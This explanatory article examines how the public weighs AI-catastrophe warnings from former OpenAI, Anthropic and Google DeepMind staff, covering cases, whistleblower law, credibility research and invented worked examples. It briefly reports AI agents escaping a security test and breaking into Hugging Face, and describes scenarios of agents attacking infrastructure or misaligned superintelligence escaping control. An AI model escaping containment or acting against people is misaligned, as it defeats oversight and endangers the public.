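# How the public receives warnings of AI catastrophe from former AI company insiders

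## Which former insiders have warned, and what they said

Since 2023, several people who helped build the most advanced artificial intelligence have left their companies and said publicly that the technology could end in catastrophe, including human extinction. Most of them come from three firms: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which was founded by former OpenAI staff and makes the Claude models; and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. They have given their warnings in resignation letters, social media posts, magazine essays and television interviews. The arguments that follow tend to confuse three separate questions, which are whether the warning is true, whether the person giving it is sincere, and whether the public believes it.

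A *former insider* is someone who has left a company building the most advanced AI systems and speaks publicly about it. A *current insider* warns while still working at such a company, as an employee or an executive. Headlines sometimes make outside experts sound like former insiders. IBTimes UK's *Former Google Engineer Believes AI Could Wipe Out Humanity Within 10 Years* introduces Nate Soares by his old job, but Soares has spent more than a decade on AI safety and is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that wants governments to halt the training of general-purpose AI. He is better thought of as an outside expert.

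The former insiders warn about *catastrophic risk*, the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, permanent loss of human control, or extinction. Most of them are concerned less with today's chatbots than with future systems, especially *superintelligence*, AI that outperforms humans in practically every field. Their technical worry is usually that *alignment*, the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend, is falling behind the growth in what the systems can do. The term *AGI* (artificial general intelligence) also appears in many of the quotations. OpenAI uses it for systems that outperform humans at most economically useful tasks, but other companies define it differently.

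### Why most of the warnings are not legal whistleblowing

In everyday speech, a *whistleblower* is someone who discloses wrongdoing or danger inside an organisation, and many of the former insiders would qualify. The legal meaning is usually narrower and depends on a breach of law. According to *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025), American states with whistleblower statutes typically protect employees who disclose an illegal act, as in California, or a serious and specific risk to public health or safety, as in New York, and who have reasonable cause to believe the allegation.

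Training a more powerful model is generally lawful. The claim that a system not yet built might escape human control in a few years is a forecast, which is hard to present as a specific danger that an inspector could examine. The person making it generally has no incriminating document, only a judgement formed close to the work. In the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), thirteen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

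The other kind of disclosure concerns past conduct, which a court can judge. In October 2024, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) reported that Suchir Balaji, a former OpenAI researcher, had accused the company of breaking copyright law when it trained its models. The article also covered the departure of Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's work on readiness for AGI, but that involved nothing a court could rule on.

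### The first cases, 2023 to 2025

Geoffrey Hinton, who did foundational work on neural networks, the technique behind today's AI, left Google in May 2023 after a decade there. He wrote on Twitter that he had left so that he could talk about the dangers without considering the effect on Google, and that Google had acted very responsibly. The evidence he offered was largely that he had changed his mind. He had once thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, and he no longer thought so. He was 75 and gave up the last stretch of a long career, and he had no quarrel with Google that a sceptic could hold against him.

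Daniel Kokotajlo's case was more complicated and mattered more for everyone who left afterwards. He joined OpenAI in 2022 (Fortune, 2024) and worked mostly on forecasting in its governance and safety teams. The fullest account is *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies. He announced his resignation in April 2024 on LessWrong, a web forum where many AI safety researchers write, and said that OpenAI was putting speed towards AGI ahead of safety. In June he wrote that he had lost confidence that the company "would behave responsibly" in building AGI. He could share only limited evidence for this publicly because he was still bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted on joining.

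He could, however, talk about the exit agreement that OpenAI gave departing employees. It permanently forbade them to criticize the company and also forbade them to mention the agreement itself. OpenAI pays staff partly in equity, which vests (becomes theirs) over time. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, risked losing vested equity that could be worth millions. AIWI traces the practice to 2017. The agreement stayed hidden because those who had signed could not mention it and, according to a commentator whom AIWI quotes, everyone before Kokotajlo had signed.

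Kokotajlo refused to sign. On 11 May he confirmed on LessWrong that the equity at stake was about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets valued the equity at $1.7 million to $2 million. He said he wanted to remain free to criticise the company in future, though he was not yet sure what he would want to say. On 17 May the journalist Kelsey Piper published an investigation of the agreements in Vox, and OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours. The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that the company would not cancel any former employee's vested equity. OpenAI then told former staff in a memo that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not they had signed. The company also dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former staff from the old clauses, unless the obligation was mutual. Altman apologised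 and said he had not known about the provisions for reclaiming equity, but Vox reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had approved them.

Under the memo's terms, then, Kokotajlo kept his equity. He accepted the loss of nearly $2 million when he had good reason to expect it, and publicity then reversed it, though retellings often say he gave the money up. The most firmly established fact to come out of the affair concerned employment contracts. It bore on the danger of AI only indirectly, by showing why the public had heard so little from people who had left.

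On the day of the Vox story, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported that Jan Leike, the head of alignment, had also left. Fortune listed eight more departures by August, including co-founder John Schulman's.

The thirteen signatories published their letter on 4 June 2024. It described risks ranging from deeper inequality and misinformation to a loss of control over AI systems that could end in human extinction, but its demands were about employees' freedom to raise concerns. The signatories asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid risk-related criticism, to set up an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent body, and to support open criticism. They also asked companies not to retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other routes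 have failed, though they conceded that once a proper anonymous channel existed, employees should try it first. As evidence of the dangers, the letter cited published statements by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several governments, and it revealed no internal findings. The signatories argued that the companies hold such findings, have weak duties to share them with governments and none to share them with the public, and have a financial interest in avoiding oversight.

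Eight of the thirteen signatories had already left their companies. Of the five current employees, four worked at OpenAI and signed anonymously, while Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave his name. Hinton endorsed the letter, as did two other prominent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". Two of the signatories who had left OpenAI, William Saunders (who testified to the US Senate that September) and Daniel Ziegler, now work at another AI company, Anthropic.

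Insiders continued to leave with warnings, but at a slower pace. Fortune (2025) reported in January that Steven Adler had left OpenAI's safety work and was calling the race to AGI a very risky gamble. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had left OpenAI in the spring of 2024, became better known for warning about China.

### The cases of 2026

Mrinank Sharma, who ran the Safeguards Research team at Anthropic, wrote the vaguest of the well-known warnings in a letter of February 2026. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* quotes his line that "the world is in peril" and notes that he did not specify why he was leaving. The closest he came to offering evidence was to say that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let one's values govern one's actions. According to Tech Brew (2026), he had in mind crises well beyond AI, and he planned to become "invisible" and study poetry.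 Although he gave up a senior post, it is a stretch to count his letter as a forecast of AI catastrophe, as headlines often have.

That same week Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist, left OpenAI and published an opinion piece in the New York Times that raised concerns about advertising in ChatGPT. She argued that users had entrusted the chatbot with an "archive of human candor", and that advertising revenue might lead the company to break its promises about how adverts would work. Her warning was more concrete than Sharma's, but it did not concern extinction. Press accounts of a "wave" of resignations tend to group her departure with his.

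Over the summer, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents (programs that act on their own over many steps) had got out of a security test in July and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic early in September became world news. The following week Bilal Chughtai, who had recently left Google DeepMind, where he worked on AGI safety and alignment, published his own warning on LinkedIn. According to Asianet Newsable, he argued that companies are trying to build systems that outperform people at nearly everything, but researchers have only an "extremely rudimentary" understanding of how to train a system whose aims match people's. He warned that a superintelligent system with the wrong aims could therefore escape control and act against humanity, and that the result could be "permanent disempowerment or death". He did not think this was inevitable,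 and he asked the companies to coordinate and end the "manic race".

Chughtai pointed to public evidence: recent AI agents that solve difficult mathematical problems, and the Hugging Face break-in, which happened at a competitor. As an insider, he adds a trained judgement about how far alignment research has got, and readers have to decide how much weight to give it. Asianet Newsable's report mentions nothing that he gave up apart from the job.

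David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he led the safety team's work on transparency. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, he also helped to draft the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of its most advanced models. In "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", published in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026, he criticised what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, watching what goes wrong and strengthening the safeguards. Robinson argued that this approach had served the company well but no longer would, because the systems had become too capable for mistakes to stay small. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, he proposed that AI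 companies work as nuclear power stations do, with layers of backup and slow planning, so that one human error cannot lead to disaster.

He based his warning partly on his own experience of one launch after another and partly on OpenAI's failure to contain its agents during testing. ynet's *עוד בכיר נוטש את OpenAI ומזהיר*, an Israeli report, describes his fairly concrete scenario, in which agents work without pause like teams of hostile hackers and shut down infrastructure such as hospitals. According to Business Today's *‘Not nearly careful enough’*, the essay mentions extinction only as the extreme case. The article also reports his view that the trouble lies deeper than particular rules or new laws. His warning is probably the easiest of the former insiders' warnings to check, since much of it describes how the company works now, and its employees can say whether he is right. An OpenAI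 spokesperson said that the company does pause training or hold models back when it needs to slow down, but did not address his point about culture.

The day before the essay appeared, the Wall Street Journal reported that three safety researchers had parted ways with OpenAI. 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports the company's explanation that the three had broken its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. ynet adds the allegation that they shared such information with outside security parties. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist until July, objected that the company had disclosed too little, because everything depends on what kind of information it was. If ynet's version is right, the three came closer to ordinary whistleblowing than Robinson did, since they would have passed on information, while he offered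 an assessment.

In November, Alex Turner, who had assessed the safety of AI systems at Google DeepMind and left in June, appeared on the Australian edition of 60 Minutes. Sky News Arabia's *باحث سابق في غوغل يحذر من خطر جائحة بالذكاء الاصطناعي* reports his warning that if people give AI systems broad powers in future, the systems might use biological laboratories to develop a pathogen and cause a pandemic. He said the danger starts when governments and armed forces let AI run functions that humans then struggle to monitor. Robinson spoke on the same programme about the July break-in.

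On 26 November, Zarkesh (2026) published *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, explaining why he had left Anthropic about three months earlier. He had joined in October 2024 and risen to lead an internal research infrastructure team. He believes that the company's founders and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, are really concerned for the world, but he thinks the problem begins with that concern. He argues that people who believe their company is more likely than its rivals to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes it easier to justify compromising on safety when caution would mean falling behind. As evidence, he describes how Anthropic's strategy changed. The company was at first unsure whether it should do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see pushing forward as desirable. Because his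 argument is about incentives, readers can assess it without taking a view on when superintelligence will arrive.

In 2024 people asked how much money Kokotajlo stood to lose, but by late 2026, with Anthropic going public, they were asking how much former insiders had made. 爱范儿 quotes a demand that everyone who quits an AI company on grounds of conscience state how much stock they hold and how much they have sold. In November the blogger Zvi noted in *AI #195* that Coxon had pledged to donate his equity.

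### What protects a leaver now

Federal law in the United States protects whistleblowers in aviation, food safety, nuclear power and mining. Wilson and colleagues found nothing equivalent for AI in June 2025. AI company employees could use two securities laws, the Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank Acts, but these cover financial misconduct. In July 2024, a group from OpenAI relied on securities law in a complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission. They argued that the company's agreements unlawfully discouraged reports to regulators, and that its failure to keep public promises on safety misled investors. Wilson and colleagues point out that, under the second argument, a company that had made no promises would have misled nobody, so its employees would have no protection. Forty-four states have a "public policy" exception that limits dismissals, but courts have required the employee to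 identify a specific statute that the employer violated.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill the federal gap. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it with bipartisan support in May 2025, and the House has a companion bill. It would make restrictive non-disclosure agreements unenforceable against protected reports, ban retaliation, let employees avoid forced arbitration and go to federal court, and provide double back pay. According to AIWI, the bill was still moving through Congress in mid-2026.

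California went further in September 2025, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. AIWI says the law's strengths include requiring only a reasonable belief in the danger, shifting the burden of proof, and allowing a court to order an employer to stop. The law also covers substantial dangers from catastrophic risk, so employees need not show that anyone broke a law, which answers part of the 2024 letter's complaint. But it protects only reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the power to act, so it would not cover an essay in The Atlantic. It also applies only to employees whose job involves managing safety risks. Federal law protects people who reveal trade secrets in confidence to officials or a lawyer, but not those who give them to the press.

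Whether former employees can warn the public depends mostly on what their old contracts say and whether the company chooses to enforce them. Since Kokotajlo's case, Anthropic has changed its approach. In 2024 it dropped non-disparagement terms from its standard severance agreements and said it would not enforce the old ones. AIWI cites the January 2026 edition of an index by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, that scores companies on whether their secrecy agreements allow safety-related whistleblowing. Anthropic received 10 out of 10 for saying explicitly that its agreements do, OpenAI and Google received 7 each, and Meta and xAI received 0.

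### Employees who warned and stayed

In July 2026, AI company employees began signing a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" without leaving their jobs. Financial Express (2026) reported that 1,386 employees of leading AI companies had signed by early September. They included Amodei and four other co-founders of Anthropic, Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, Meta's AI chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. Two years earlier, only one current employee had signed the Right to Warn letter by name.

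The 2026 statement asks for less than many former insiders do. It says that a good outcome from AI is "not guaranteed" and that society may need the option to buy time, and it urges the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Because it asks only for the ability to slow down, people can sign it whatever they think about slowing down today. It blames competitive pressure, which keeps any one company from slowing down alone, and accuses nobody, so a chief executive can sign it without embarrassment.

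Some current insiders have gone further in their own statements. Around the start of September, Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that when Coxon resigned, senior colleagues who were staying at Anthropic publicly endorsed his view of the danger. Leavers and stayers may not differ much by now on the size of the risk, but they do differ in what they say about the employer. Robinson and Zarkesh say that a particular company is failing in a particular way, a claim that the text with 1,386 signatures does not make.

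## How listeners weigh a warning from someone with a stake

Hardly anyone who reads a warning from an AI researcher can check it, because most readers have not seen the systems and would struggle to judge the state of alignment research if they had. They judge the speaker instead. Psychologists use the term *source credibility* for how far listeners think a speaker knows the truth and is willing to tell it. *Do You Trust ChatGPT?* (Huschens, Briesch and colleagues, 2023) uses the usual names for these two parts, competence and trustworthiness. Former insiders tend to be seen as competent, but they have more trouble being seen as trustworthy, because nearly everyone with inside knowledge of an AI company has had shares in it, friends or rivals there, or a reputation that depended on it.

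### The same words from different people

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave Yale history students a booklet of four short articles on open questions. One was about whether anyone could yet build a practicable atomic submarine, and another was about whether television would close cinemas. The text of each version of an article was identical for all its readers, but the name at the foot varied. Some students saw the submarine article attributed to Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the atomic bomb laboratory, and others saw it attributed to Pravda, the Soviet party newspaper. Five days earlier, 93.7% of the students had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy, compared with 1.3% for Pravda.

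The main analysis covered the 61 students who attended all three sessions. Their opinions moved towards the article's position in a net 23.0% of cases when it came from a trusted source and 6.6% when it came from a distrusted one. The gap was widest on the submarine, at 36% for the trusted source and zero for the distrusted one, while on the cinemas the distrusted source was slightly more persuasive. The students learned the facts equally well from both kinds of source, getting about 3.3 of 4 quiz questions right, so they had understood the Pravda article but did not believe it.

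The students' prior opinions mattered about as much as the source's name. Students who initially disagreed with a trusted source judged its conclusion justified in 50.0% of cases, compared with 51.2% for those who initially agreed with a distrusted source.

Four weeks later, the gap had disappeared. Agreement with the trusted sources had fallen by 10.7 points, and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen by 7.4. Hovland and two earlier colleagues had named this rise the "sleeper effect". Hovland and Weiss suggested that people retain an argument longer than their reason for rejecting it. They did not expect the effect when a speaker is so closely linked to a position that thinking of the issue brings the speaker to mind. A warning that became news because someone resigned over it is probably such a case, so a reader who distrusted the person at first may well still discount the message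 a month later.

The experiment is limited because its readers were a captive audience of students. It also had no neutral source for comparison, so the results don't show how much of the difference came from trust in one source and how much from distrust of the other. They don't separate competence from trustworthiness either, since Oppenheimer knew more about atomic power than a Pravda journalist and also had less reason to mislead Americans about it. *When Do Sources Persuade?* (2022) notes that later experiments have often kept this kind of contrast between famous or stereotyped sources. Former insiders are different because their old jobs gave them both knowledge, which makes them more competent, and a stake, which gives listeners a reason to trust them less.

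### Speaking against one's own interest

*On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (Walster, Aronson and Abrahams, 1966) tested a speaker with almost no standing. Readers saw an interview in which a convicted criminal or a prosecutor argued for giving the law either more power or less. The criminal persuaded nobody when he argued for less power, but when he argued for more, against his own interest, he did about as well as the prosecutor making the same case.

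Politicians can benefit in the same way. In the experiments reported in *Politicians and trustworthiness* (2010), participants trusted a candidate who praised an opponent more than one who acted in the usual self-serving way. They were also more willing to consider voting for the candidate who gave praise, whatever that candidate's party.

Listeners need to know a speaker's interest before they can take it into account, and people disagree about what AI companies' interests are. A listener who thinks the companies want calm customers and light regulation will hear an employee's warning as a statement against interest, while one who thinks talk of dangerous power helps sell the product will hear the same warning as the expected sales pitch.

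Eagly, Wood and Chaiken (1978), in *Causal Inferences About Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change*, explained how listeners make this judgement. Wendy Wood described the experiment in her master's thesis, *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (1978). Participants read about a small western town whose main employer was polluting a river. The company could change its waste disposal thoroughly and risk financial trouble, or change it gradually and risk ruining the river for good. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favour of the environment. The experimenters varied whether he had previously worked with industrial or environmental interests, and whether his audience was company workers or environmentalists and people who made their living from tourism.

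The speaker's past gave participants a reason to suspect *knowledge bias*, a one-sided view of the facts. When he had an environmental background, they judged his pro-environment speech sincere but were less persuaded than when he had an industrial background. They could also suspect *reporting bias* because of his audience, since he might know better and still say what suited him. When he gave the speech to environmentalists, participants thought he was insincere and were less persuaded than when he gave it to company workers.

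The distinction between reporting bias and knowledge bias helps explain why arguments about a former insider's motives so often settle nothing. Shares, a salary and a non-disparagement clause all produce reporting bias, and a person who gives them up removes much of the reason to suspect it, but doesn't reduce knowledge bias. Many safety researchers feared a catastrophe before they joined an AI lab, and they have spent their working lives among people who share that fear. A sceptic can accept that such a person is entirely honest and still think their judgement is skewed.

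In *When Sources Honestly Provide Their Biased Opinion*, Wallace, Wegener and Petty (2020) set out to show that listeners distinguish bias from dishonesty. One of their experiments, which Courthouse News reports had 169 undergraduate participants, used a story about aid workers in which one of them, Roger, recommended sending help to a place called Rutu. According to Science 2.0's *Fake News Or Just Bias Different From Our Own*, participants who learned that Roger had previously worked there thought him biased and gave his advice less credit, but still considered him trustworthy, expert and likeable. Wallace gives the everyday example of a grandmother who calls her grandson the best footballer around without anyone thinking she is lying.

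According to Mimikama's *Almost as unbelievable as fake news*, a further study by the same researchers, then unpublished, found that changing position makes a biased but honest speaker more credible, but not a dishonest one. Only strong evidence is likely to have changed the biased speaker's mind. If that holds up, it favours Geoffrey Hinton, who changed his mind, more than a researcher who was alarmed from the start.

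#### How large the effect is

Wood listed nine earlier studies, including Walster's, in which speakers who took an unexpected position generally seemed more honest and impartial and were more persuasive. She also cited failures to find this effect, and noted that few researchers had measured what listeners expected. In her own experiment, 288 women students read an interview in which a student called Jim took a position on restricting pornography on campus. An earlier interview had shown some of them that he was strongly for or against free speech, so his position either fitted his outlook or went against it.

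Readers clearly saw Jim as less biased when his view went against his outlook, and they attributed that view more to the factual evidence. The effect on their own opinions is a less secure finding. It was weak and fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance, and neither group's opinions differed reliably from those of readers who knew nothing about Jim. The thesis's discussion treats the surprising speaker as more persuasive, but one sentence in the thesis reports the opposite.

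Two of her side results bear on warnings of catastrophe. An extreme position still benefited from surprise, although she had expected readers to refuse to believe that facts could lead anyone to it. Her extreme position was only that pornography "definitely" should or should not be allowed, which is far less extreme than a warning of human extinction. Readers also remembered fewer of Jim's arguments when he surprised them. Wood thinks they had found a good enough reason to trust him and so paid less attention to his arguments.

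People read more closely when a subject matters to them. In *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, Chaiken (1980) told some students they would later have to discuss the topic of a message. Six arguments persuaded these students more than two did, and the speaker's likability made no difference. Students who expected to discuss something else relied on how much they liked the speaker. Someone scrolling past a headline about a resignation is more like the second group, and may be persuaded mostly by the resignation itself.

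### Costly signals and cheap talk

Economists ask how much a dishonest person would lose by making the same statement. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) considered employers who cannot tell productive applicants from unproductive ones. In his simplest case, productive workers produce 2 and unproductive workers produce 1, and a unit of education costs them 0.5 and 1 respectively. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least *y* units of education and 1 to everybody else. Meeting the requirement leaves an unproductive worker with 2 − *y*, which is less than 1 if *y* is more than 1, and a productive worker with 2 − *y*/2, which is more than 1 if *y* is less than 2. If employers set *y* between 1 and 2, only the productive workers will meet the requirement, so a diploma identifies them even if they learned nothing useful.

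A diploma is a *costly signal*, one that is hard to send unless it is sincere. A resignation can work this way too. Suppose anyone who quits with a public warning gains *G* in attention or a new career, and loses *C* in salary, shares and friendships. People who believe in the danger also gain *B* from having warned the public. If *C* lies between *G* and *G* + *B*, only believers will quit.

The size of *C* therefore matters. Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's exit agreement was a strong signal of this type. The same words from someone who had already sold a fortune in shares would be a weaker signal, which is the sensible part of the demand that former employees disclose their holdings. But when *C* rises above *G* + *B*, even believers stay quiet, so the silence of OpenAI's former staff before 2024 was poor evidence that they had no concerns.

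Even a resignation that involves a large sacrifice signals only what the resigner believes. Resigners know their own beliefs, as workers in Spence's model know their own productivity, but they don't know in the same way whether an AI system will escape human control. In the terms of Eagly and her colleagues, the sacrifice counters suspicion of reporting bias (that speakers are misstating their beliefs) but not of knowledge bias (that the beliefs themselves are skewed).

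Many speakers lose nothing by giving a warning. An executive who tells a conference that AI could end in disaster usually keeps the same job and the same shares. Economists call this *cheap talk*. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that listeners can still learn from it as long as the speaker's aims are not too far from their own.

In their standard example, the truth is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only the speaker knows it. The listener wants to act on the true number, but the speaker wants the listener to act on a number higher by a fixed amount *b*. The listener can't rely on an exact report, because the speaker would inflate it, the listener would learn to subtract, and the speaker would inflate it further. A vaguer report can be credible. If *b* is 0.1, the speaker can credibly say whether the number is above or below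 0.3. The listener then acts on the midpoint of the reported range, which is 0.65 for "above" and 0.15 for "below". If the number is exactly 0.3, the speaker wants the listener to act on 0.4, which is equally far from both midpoints, so the speaker gains nothing by choosing one report over the other. Once *b* reaches 0.25, the listener can learn nothing from any message.

On this account, an executive's statement that the danger is serious can deserve some weight even when the same executive's specific estimate, such as 25%, deserves very little. How much weight depends on how far the executive's interests diverge from the public's, which people also disagree about.

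In *The Value of Biased Information*, Calvert (1985) added that a biased adviser can be more useful than a neutral one. In an invented example that follows his reasoning, a listener puts the chance of high danger at 20% and would support strict limits on AI only above 50%. A neutral adviser warns 70% of the time if the danger is high and 30% if it is not. This adviser's warning raises the listener's estimate to about 37%, and reassurance lowers it to about 10%, so neither changes the listener's decision. Another adviser leans heavily towards reassurance and warns only 30% of the time if the danger is high and 3% if it is not. A warning from this adviser raises the estimate to about 71%, enough for the listener to support strict limits. This is the same effect that Walster and her colleagues produced with their criminal, but Calvert's reasoning involves no psychology.

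### A worked example

The next figures are also invented. Nobody can measure the real ones, because that would require knowing which AI companies are dangerous and which are safe, and how many people resigned from each.

A listener thinks there is a 20% chance that the danger is high, then hears an executive warn the public. The listener believes such executives would warn with probability 0.8 if the danger were high and 0.6 if it were not, since warning also makes them look responsible. Out of 1,000 such situations, the danger is high in 200, and the executive warns in 160 of them. The danger is not high in the other 800, and the executive warns in 480 of those. The danger is therefore high in 160 of the 640 situations with a warning, so hearing one raises the listener's estimate from 20% to 25%.

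In the next case, a particular employee, whose name the listener already knew, resigns and warns. The chance of this employee doing so is only 1% if the danger is high, and 0.2% if it is not. The same calculation gives 2 dangerous cases against 1.6 safe ones, so the listener's estimate of the probability that the danger is high rises from 20% to about 56%.

The employee's warning is much better evidence than the executive's, even though the executive is far more likely to speak up whether or not the danger is high. The strength of the evidence depends on the *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable the warning is if the danger is high than if it is not. That ratio is about 1.3 for the executive (0.8 to 0.6) and 5 for the employee.

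The ratio of 5 assumes that the employee learned something at work. Suppose instead that the employee had believed in the danger for years before joining and would probably have left in alarm sooner or later, whatever the company was doing. The probability of resigning might then be 1% if the danger is high and 0.8% if it is not. The resignation would be just as sincere and costly, but because of knowledge bias it would raise the listener's estimate only from 20% to about 24%, however much equity the employee gave up.

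### Why "someone quit" is weak evidence

Most readers first hear of these insiders when they resign. Reporters do not write about the employees who stay, so a reader learns from the headline only that one of many employees has quit and issued a warning.

Suppose the company has 1,000 employees like the one above, each deciding independently. If the danger is high, the chance that at least one of them quits and warns is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, which is over 99.99%. If it is not high, the chance is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. Because a warning is likely in either case, hearing one raises the listener's estimate that the danger is high only from 20% to about 22%. The same resignation raises the estimate by 36 percentage points for a listener who had that particular employee in mind beforehand.

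The number of people who leave is much more informative. At these rates, a reader should expect about ten departures if the danger is high and about two if it is not.

| Employees out of 1,000 who quit and warn | Listener's estimate that the danger is high (20% before) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2% |
| 4 | 5% |
| 5 | 21% |
| 6 | 57% |
| 8 | 97% |

Two departures should reassure the listener, because many more people should have left a dangerous company. After five, the listener's estimate of the danger should be roughly where it started, and each further departure multiplies the odds that the company is dangerous by about five.

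These figures are too precise to trust in practice because they assume known rates and people who decide independently, which AI safety researchers do not. They have often read the same essays and worked on the same teams, and when one of them leaves, the others hear the reasons in detail. In the extreme case, the 1,000 employees form 100 circles of ten friends, and each circle stays or leaves together, at the same rates of 1% and 0.2%. Ten people leaving together is then a single event that moves the listener to about 36%, whereas ten independent departures would have moved the same listener to 99.9%.

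If ten friends leave a company after seeing the same alarming test result, they have only one observation between them, but it may be a very good one, and their departure brings it to public attention. If they instead share an outlook they held before they were hired, their departure gives the public much less information. Outsiders usually cannot tell which is the case.

The count can also mislead. The thirteen people who signed the 2024 letter on the right to warn agreed on a common text, so their signatures are not thirteen separate assessments of the danger. Resignations over other matters, such as Zoë Hitzig's over advertising, do not belong in the count. Readers also need to know how many comparable people stayed, because ten departures from a team of thirty would mean something very different from ten from a company of several thousand.

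### Two insiders from other industries

Jeffrey Wigand and Frances Haugen publicly accused their former employers long enough ago that we can now see the results. The public did not have to rely on either one's word alone.

Wigand headed research and development at Brown & Williamson, one of the largest American tobacco companies, until it fired him in March 1993. In 1995 he gave CBS's 60 Minutes an interview and testified in a Mississippi lawsuit. He said that the company used ammonia compounds to strengthen nicotine's effect, that its lawyers had doctored the minutes of a scientific meeting, and that its chief executive had lied to Congress about addiction. CBS feared a lawsuit and did not broadcast the full interview until February 1996, after the Wall Street Journal had published his testimony.

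According to *The Man Who Knew Too Much*, Brenner's (1996) Vanity Fair profile, Wigand went from a salary of $300,000 to about $30,000 as a schoolteacher. That loss did little to make him more credible, because he had not chosen it, and an employer can always describe a man it has fired as disgruntled. He did choose to break his confidentiality agreement, for which Brown & Williamson sued him.

The company's investigators compiled a dossier of about 500 pages that portrayed Wigand as a habitual liar and accused him of shoplifting, among other things. Company representatives offered it to journalists. The Wall Street Journal checked the allegations and reported that many of the serious ones rested on thin or contradictory evidence. The attack was meant to make people suspect reporting bias, and it might have worked better if Wigand had been the only source.

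The most important papers came from Merrell Williams, not Wigand. Williams, a paralegal at a law firm that worked for Brown & Williamson, had secretly copied thousands of pages of the company's internal documents. Newspapers reported on them in 1994, and the Journal of the American Medical Association published analyses of them in July 1995. In a 1963 memo, the company's general counsel had written that it was in the business of selling nicotine, "an addictive drug". Readers who thought Wigand was a liar still had to explain that sentence, which the lawyer had written for colleagues, not for the public.

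Wigand had little visible effect on polls about whether smoking causes lung cancer, because nearly all Americans already believed it did. When Gallup asked in 1954 whether smoking was one of the causes, 41% said yes. By 1990, before the public had heard of Wigand, the figure was above 90%, and it was still there in 1999. His testimony and the Williams papers had their effect in litigation, and in 1998 the largest tobacco companies agreed to pay 46 states more than $200 billion over 25 years.

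Haugen had been a product manager on the Facebook team that dealt with election interference and misinformation. She left in May 2021 with copies of tens of thousands of pages of internal documents, which she gave to the Wall Street Journal, Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission. The Journal began its series on them in September. She revealed her name on 60 Minutes on 3 October and testified to the Senate two days later. The best-known item was a slide from the company's own research on Instagram: "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls".

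Facebook mostly questioned Haugen's competence. After the hearing, a spokesperson said that she had worked there for less than two years, had no direct reports and had never attended a decision-making meeting with top executives. Mark Zuckerberg wrote that her account gave a false picture of the company. Other critics looked for a stake and pointed out that a foundation of the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar supported her allies. Haugen told the New York Times that her cryptocurrency investments had left her financially secure. In the terms used above, her wealth made *C* smaller, so her departure was a weaker signal than it would have been for a colleague who needed the salary.

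None of this discredited the slide. Facebook's researchers had written it for their own managers, with no outside audience to please, and it went against their employer's interest. The company had to dispute what the slide meant. It replied that the figure applied only to girls who already had body image problems, and that the same research showed Instagram helping teenagers in other ways. Outsiders could follow this argument about evidence without forming an opinion of Haugen.

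A CNN poll in November 2021, after Haugen's disclosures, found that 76% of American adults thought Facebook made society worse. In 2020, the Pew Research Center had found that 64% already thought social media had a mostly negative effect on the country, but the two questions differ too much to show whether opinion changed. Pew did ask one relevant question in the same form before and after her disclosures. In April 2021, 56% of Americans wanted more regulation of major technology companies. A year later 44% did, and support had fallen most among Republicans. Without a comparison group, we can't tell whether support would have fallen further without her disclosures.

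## How one resignation became world news

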